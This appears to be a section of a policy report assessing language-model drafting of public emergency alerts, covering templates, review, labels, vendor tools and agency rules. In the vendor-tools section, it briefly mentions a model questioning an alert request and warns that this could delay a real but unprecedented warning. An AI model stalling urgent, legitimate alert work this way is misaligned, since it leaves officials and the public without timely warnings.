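The Message Design Dashboard is software based on the lexicon. An official answers prompts about the emergency, and the Dashboard drafts a 90-character and a 360-character alert, according to FEMA's *Integrated Public Alert & Warning System* page. Version 2.0, released in April 2025, added missing-person and all-clear messages. Sutton's team trained more than 500 emergency managers to use the Dashboard before the team's FEMA contract ended in May 2025. In *Local Officials Have a Powerful Tool to Warn Residents of Emergencies*, Hawes (2025) reported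 for ProPublica that thousands more still need training and are not required to learn the tool.

The Dashboard doesn't guarantee fidelity, because an official types in the facts. If the official enters 7:45 instead of 6:45, the alert will be clear and complete but give the wrong time. Copying the values from the CAP record would prevent that error, at least when the alert restates another agency's bulletin.

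### The experiment on standardized messages

In *The Complete Message is the Best Message*, Sutton, Olson and colleagues (2025) compared lexicon messages with the kind offices normally send. They assigned each of 973 people from New York City to one of five hazards (a blackout, a police incident, an infectious disease, heavy snow or a chemical release) and one of three message types. This made 15 groups of about 65 people.

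The police incident shows how the message types differed. The incomplete standard message told people to stay inside and lock their doors because of an incident "in your area", but named no sender or street. The complete standard message named the city's emergency office and said that West 51st Street was closed between two avenues. The lexicon message also named the office, warned of possible road closures, and told people to avoid the area around a specific intersection.

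People who received the lexicon messages scored highest on understanding, belief and self-efficacy (confidence that they could do what the message asked). The message types did not differ on the other five outcomes, which included seeing the threat as personal and being able to decide what to do (Sutton, 2025, *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts*). A replication with 1,676 people in Detroit, Phoenix, San Diego, St. Louis and Tampa also favored the lexicon.

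This is good evidence for standardized messages, with some limits. Participants reported their reactions to a hypothetical alert, and people facing a real one may act differently. The messages differed in advice and detail as well as format. The team that tested the lexicon had also built it. None of the messages came from a language model, so the experiment can't show whether a template is better than a good AI draft.

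The study also did not measure fidelity. Readers found the lexicon message easier to understand, but its phrase "road closures and traffic delays possible" would be an understatement if a police bulletin had reported that West 51st Street was closed.

### Checking the input

These methods don't help if the software starts from the wrong message. Before calling a model or filling a template, the software should run the same checks for tests, updates and cancellations that it runs on a finished alert. It should repeat them just before sending, because an official may take several minutes to approve a draft. The model should also receive the full bulletin, including the description and instructions, since a change may appear only in those parts.

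Cancellations need their own templates. The template in Sutton's slides says that the hazard "is no longer threatening" and tells people what they can resume. In experiments summarized in the slides, complete messages of this kind reduced people's need to search for information and made it easier to decide what to do. But an agency can downgrade a warning without canceling it. When forecasters reduced Hawaii's tsunami warning to an advisory in July 2025, "no longer threatening" would have falsely reassured people. The software should offer the cancellation template only when an official has declared the danger over.

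An empty list of alerts can mean that no alert exists, or that the download failed. The software should record which one happened and use fixed text for each case:

| Result of the check | Text |
|---|---|
| The check worked and found no alert | "No Weather Service alerts for Carr County as of 6:14 PM." |
| The check failed or is out of date | "We can't check for alerts right now. Go to weather.gov." |
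| The service doesn't cover the place | "We don't have alerts for this location." |

Code should add the disclosure that a model can't see live alerts, because asking the model to include it is unreliable. In tests by Fadurudeen, telling the model to make this disclosure did not reduce false reassurance. A system that rewrites bulletins can also avoid false alarms on days without a bulletin by not calling the model.

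In *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (June 2026), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposes to authenticate every radio and television alert before broadcast and to give each alert a universal identifier so that equipment can block duplicates. Authentication would stop impostors from sending alerts, but an authorized office could still send the wrong wind speed.

### The person who approves the alert

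Nearly every proposal for AI-written alerts includes a human who approves the draft. In the US system, an official at the authorized agency decides whether to send the alert, and therefore also takes responsibility for its text.

Often, the person who asks a language model to draft an alert has no colleague available to read it. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) cites Argonne National Laboratory figures showing that most local agencies have at most one full-time employee, and almost one in four have nobody assigned specifically to emergency management. A rule that two people must approve each alert would be sensible in a large city, but many counties could not follow it because the person who requested the draft will also have to approve it.

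The person sending an alert is under pressure. In Rolling Stone's *Inside the Unregulated Patchwork*, an official who used to send alerts said the moments before pushing the button were always stressful and some people freeze. The Weather Service's translation pilot gave forecasters an hour to review each draft, which is longer than the Carr County warning lasted.

No published experiment appears to have measured how many errors officials catch in AI-written alerts. The nearest evidence, on the errors they would have to catch, comes from *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), which compared situation reports by language models with professional ones from past disasters. For Cyclone Idai, drafts written to a standard outline covered that outline about as fully as the professional reports did. But for Idai and two hurricanes, only 5% to 11% of the same day's official figures had an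 exact match in the drafts. The drafts also stated their date, issuing organization and update number less often than the professional reports did. The paper advises reviewers to check figures, dates and sources rather than headings.

Some of that weakness probably came from the input, since drafting should work better with access to official figures, according to the paper. A model given the bulletin should do much better. Still, a draft with all the right headings gives a busy reader the impression that someone has checked it.

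Reviewers also need to know what to look for. After the Weather Service posted its map of invented Idaho towns, Claire Wardle, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told Mellen that people who haven't been trained to double-check place names and logos won't realize they are making a mistake.

The approval screen should make the alert easy to check. It could show the bulletin beside the alert, link each value to its source, and list separately every sentence that has no match in the bulletin. If the bulletin changes before the official approves the alert, the approval request should expire. If nobody responds in time, sending an unreviewed draft and sending nothing are both risky. For urgent warnings, the better default is to send a fixed template filled with the bulletin's values.

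An office can test its reviewers with a private drill in which officials check drafts, some of which contain a changed time or an invented road closure. Ten altered drafts are too few to judge an official, because someone who catches five could have a true catch rate anywhere from 24% to 76%. Pooling the results over a year would give a useful estimate.

### Credibility, labels and disclaimers

Readers may not be suspicious of AI-written messages. Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* describes a University of Texas project with the city of Austin. The researchers first surveyed residents who spoke Spanish, Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese or Korean about preparedness, trust in government and AI. In February 2025 they ran emergency preparedness ads on Facebook, some written by AI and some by people, and compared clicks, comments and likes. The AI-written ads raised more concern, while the human-written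 ones made people feel safer. People often found the AI-written messages more credible.

The article gives no sample size or effect size, and it doesn't explain how the team measured credibility. Clicks and likes don't measure whether someone believes a message. Facebook also chooses who sees an ad, so the two sets may have reached different people. An ad about preparing for a freeze is also very different from an alert that sets off a phone at night. The finding is a reason to take fluent errors seriously, but it is too weak to predict how people would respond to a warning.

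Lucy Atkinson, one of the researchers, thought the extra concern could be useful because people who feel safe may not prepare. That is reasonable for a general reminder, but in an alert about a minor flood, extra concern could mean that the wording overstates the danger.

Labeling an alert as written with AI may make readers less careful. Cheng's *Building trust in AI during crises* reports on surveys of crisis communicators and the public in the United States and the United Kingdom. Clear disclosure that AI had helped write a message increased trust, especially when the message mentioned human oversight. In the United States, higher trust in AI also made people more likely to share messages. Cheng gives no figures, but if the result holds, a label would make people more likely to believe and pass on an alert, whether or not it was accurate.

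A label that mentions human review is false if the official approved the draft without reading it. The label "Written by AI, reviewed by staff." also takes up 33 characters, more than a third of a short alert's 90. The 88-character version for Carr County has room for only two more characters.

Disclaimers have similar problems. Some readers never see them, as with CrimeRadar's, and others can't act on them, as with the Weather Service's note on its translations. A warning that text "may contain errors" doesn't identify which part to doubt. A link to the original bulletin is more useful to people who have time to open it. Labels are still useful in an agency's records, where investigators may need to know which model wrote a draft and who approved it.

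### Two vendor tools

Guidehouse's *Harnessing AI in aiding with emergency alerts and warnings* describes a trial for St. Mary's County, Maryland. The researchers gave a public language model the Warning Lexicon's guidance, federal hazard data and local demographics, then tested it with short inputs about simulated emergencies. Guidehouse reports that the model wrote complete messages within seconds and kept to the character limits. One native Spanish speaker rated its translations about 98% accurate.

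Guidehouse is a consultancy that sells AI services, and it didn't publish a count of factual errors or use the system in a real emergency. "98% accurate" is also hard to interpret. If it refers to words, a 50-word alert would contain about one wrong word, which could be harmless or could change the meaning, as "from" in place of "until" would. The one error Guidehouse describes, an awkward verb for "tune in", was harmless. A model that always produces all five contents from a brief prompt may also be adding details that the prompt didn't contain, and Guidehouse doesn't say how often this happened.

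In one test, the model questioned a request for a volcano alert in Maryland. Such questions would catch some typing errors and hoaxes, but they would also delay the official's draft if the model questioned a real but unprecedented flood.

The other tool is a prompt of about 31,000 tokens from Preparedness Innovations, the company behind Preppr.ai. Anyone can copy the prompt from *Project Licensing and Attributions*. It contains the Warning Lexicon's text and instructions for a model to collect the hazard, source, location, impacts, timing and protective actions one at a time, and never to assume information. The model then rates the draft's compliance as high, medium or low confidence, and the user can override its warnings.

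Having the model ask for missing facts is a good design because it gives the model an alternative to inventing them. The confidence ratings deserve less weight, because the model that wrote the text also assigns them and may repeat its mistake. The company provides no test of how often either part works. The prompt is also many times longer than the bulletin the model would work from, and nobody has measured whether that matters.

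The best idea in the prompt is its stated purpose of building a library of alerts in advance, including updates and "threat has passed" messages. An official can spend a week checking a template, and experts can comment on it. When a storm comes, code only has to fill in the blanks. This keeps much of the model's help with plain wording, but the model writes nothing during the emergency, when errors are hardest to catch.

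### What agencies permit

US rules mostly govern how alerts are delivered, not who or what writes them. The FCC regulates carriers and broadcasters, but as Sutton told Congress in December 2025, its rules don't apply directly to the agencies that write alerts. FEMA controls access to IPAWS but doesn't require an office to have templates or an internal policy on using the system. It also doesn't appear to have published a rule that specifically allows or bans AI drafting. Local offices therefore set their own rules, and Bittle found that most agencies don't permit generative AI.

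The National Weather Service doesn't prohibit the use of AI for public content, but John Sokich, who worked there for 45 years, told Mellen that its policy is to label experimental products and test them rigorously before regular use. He thought the missing label on the Idaho map was "just an oversight".

The agency is more cautious with phone alerts. It sends all of them in English and Spanish, but the Spanish versions use templates developed with FEMA and the FCC instead of AI translation, according to Nextgov's *National Weather Service's AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026). From 2028, carriers will also have to support template alerts in English and 14 other languages. The agency does use AI to translate other products, but GAO's *Weather Safety* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, found that this project had no measurable performance goals and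 recommended setting some.

The Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2026) sets terms for responsible use across its bureaus, including the Geological Survey, which issues earthquake alerts. The National Hurricane Center tests AI weather models before using them for operational decisions and treats their output as guidance for forecasters, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. This practice applies to predictions, but it would suit text generators equally well.

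### The case for AI drafting, and the case against

People can also die when an alert is late or never sent. Hawes describes emergencies in which officials sent confusing or delayed alerts, or none, with terrible consequences. Guidehouse cites New York City's alerts after an earthquake in April 2024, which went out nearly 25 minutes late. Human writers leave out basic facts and use jargon, and many offices have no one trained to write better alerts. If a model makes one error in 100 alerts but helps an office send dozens that would otherwise have gone out late or not at all, the public could be safer with the model.

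The need for translation is the strongest part of this case. GAO reports that about 26 million people in the United States have limited English, yet state and local agencies sent most of their phone alerts only in English from December 2019 through December 2024. Those alerts can include evacuation orders, which the Weather Service doesn't issue. A resident who can't read the order in English benefits a lot from a slightly flawed translation, as long as the order itself is translated correctly.

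The argument against drafting alerts with language models is that templates offer many of the same benefits with fewer new risks. The Dashboard is free, prompts officials for the essential contents and can't make up details such as a downed power line. Faster writing also doesn't fix every delay, because an official may have a good draft ready but freeze or be unsure whether the danger justifies an alert.

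A mistake in an alert can also do harm after the emergency ends, because people who turn off phone alerts in response will miss the next one, possibly from another agency. Sutton cautions that researchers don't know whether alert fatigue is why people opt out, but the public and practitioners both say that irrelevant, frequent and poorly written alerts cause fatigue.

For a severe thunderstorm with a complete CAP record, there is a stronger case for a template than for an AI draft, because the bulletin already supplies every value and the advice rarely changes. But there may be no suitable template for a chemical leak with an odd-shaped danger zone, or for an evacuation order that an office needs in Vietnamese within minutes. In those cases, the realistic alternative to an AI draft could be a rushed human draft or no alert at all.

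An office could test this before the next emergency by giving the same officials a set of past bulletins, half to handle with the Dashboard and half with a model. It would record how long each alert took, how many errors it contained and whether the official sent it. The set should include some bulletins that fit no template, because the two sides disagree most about those.
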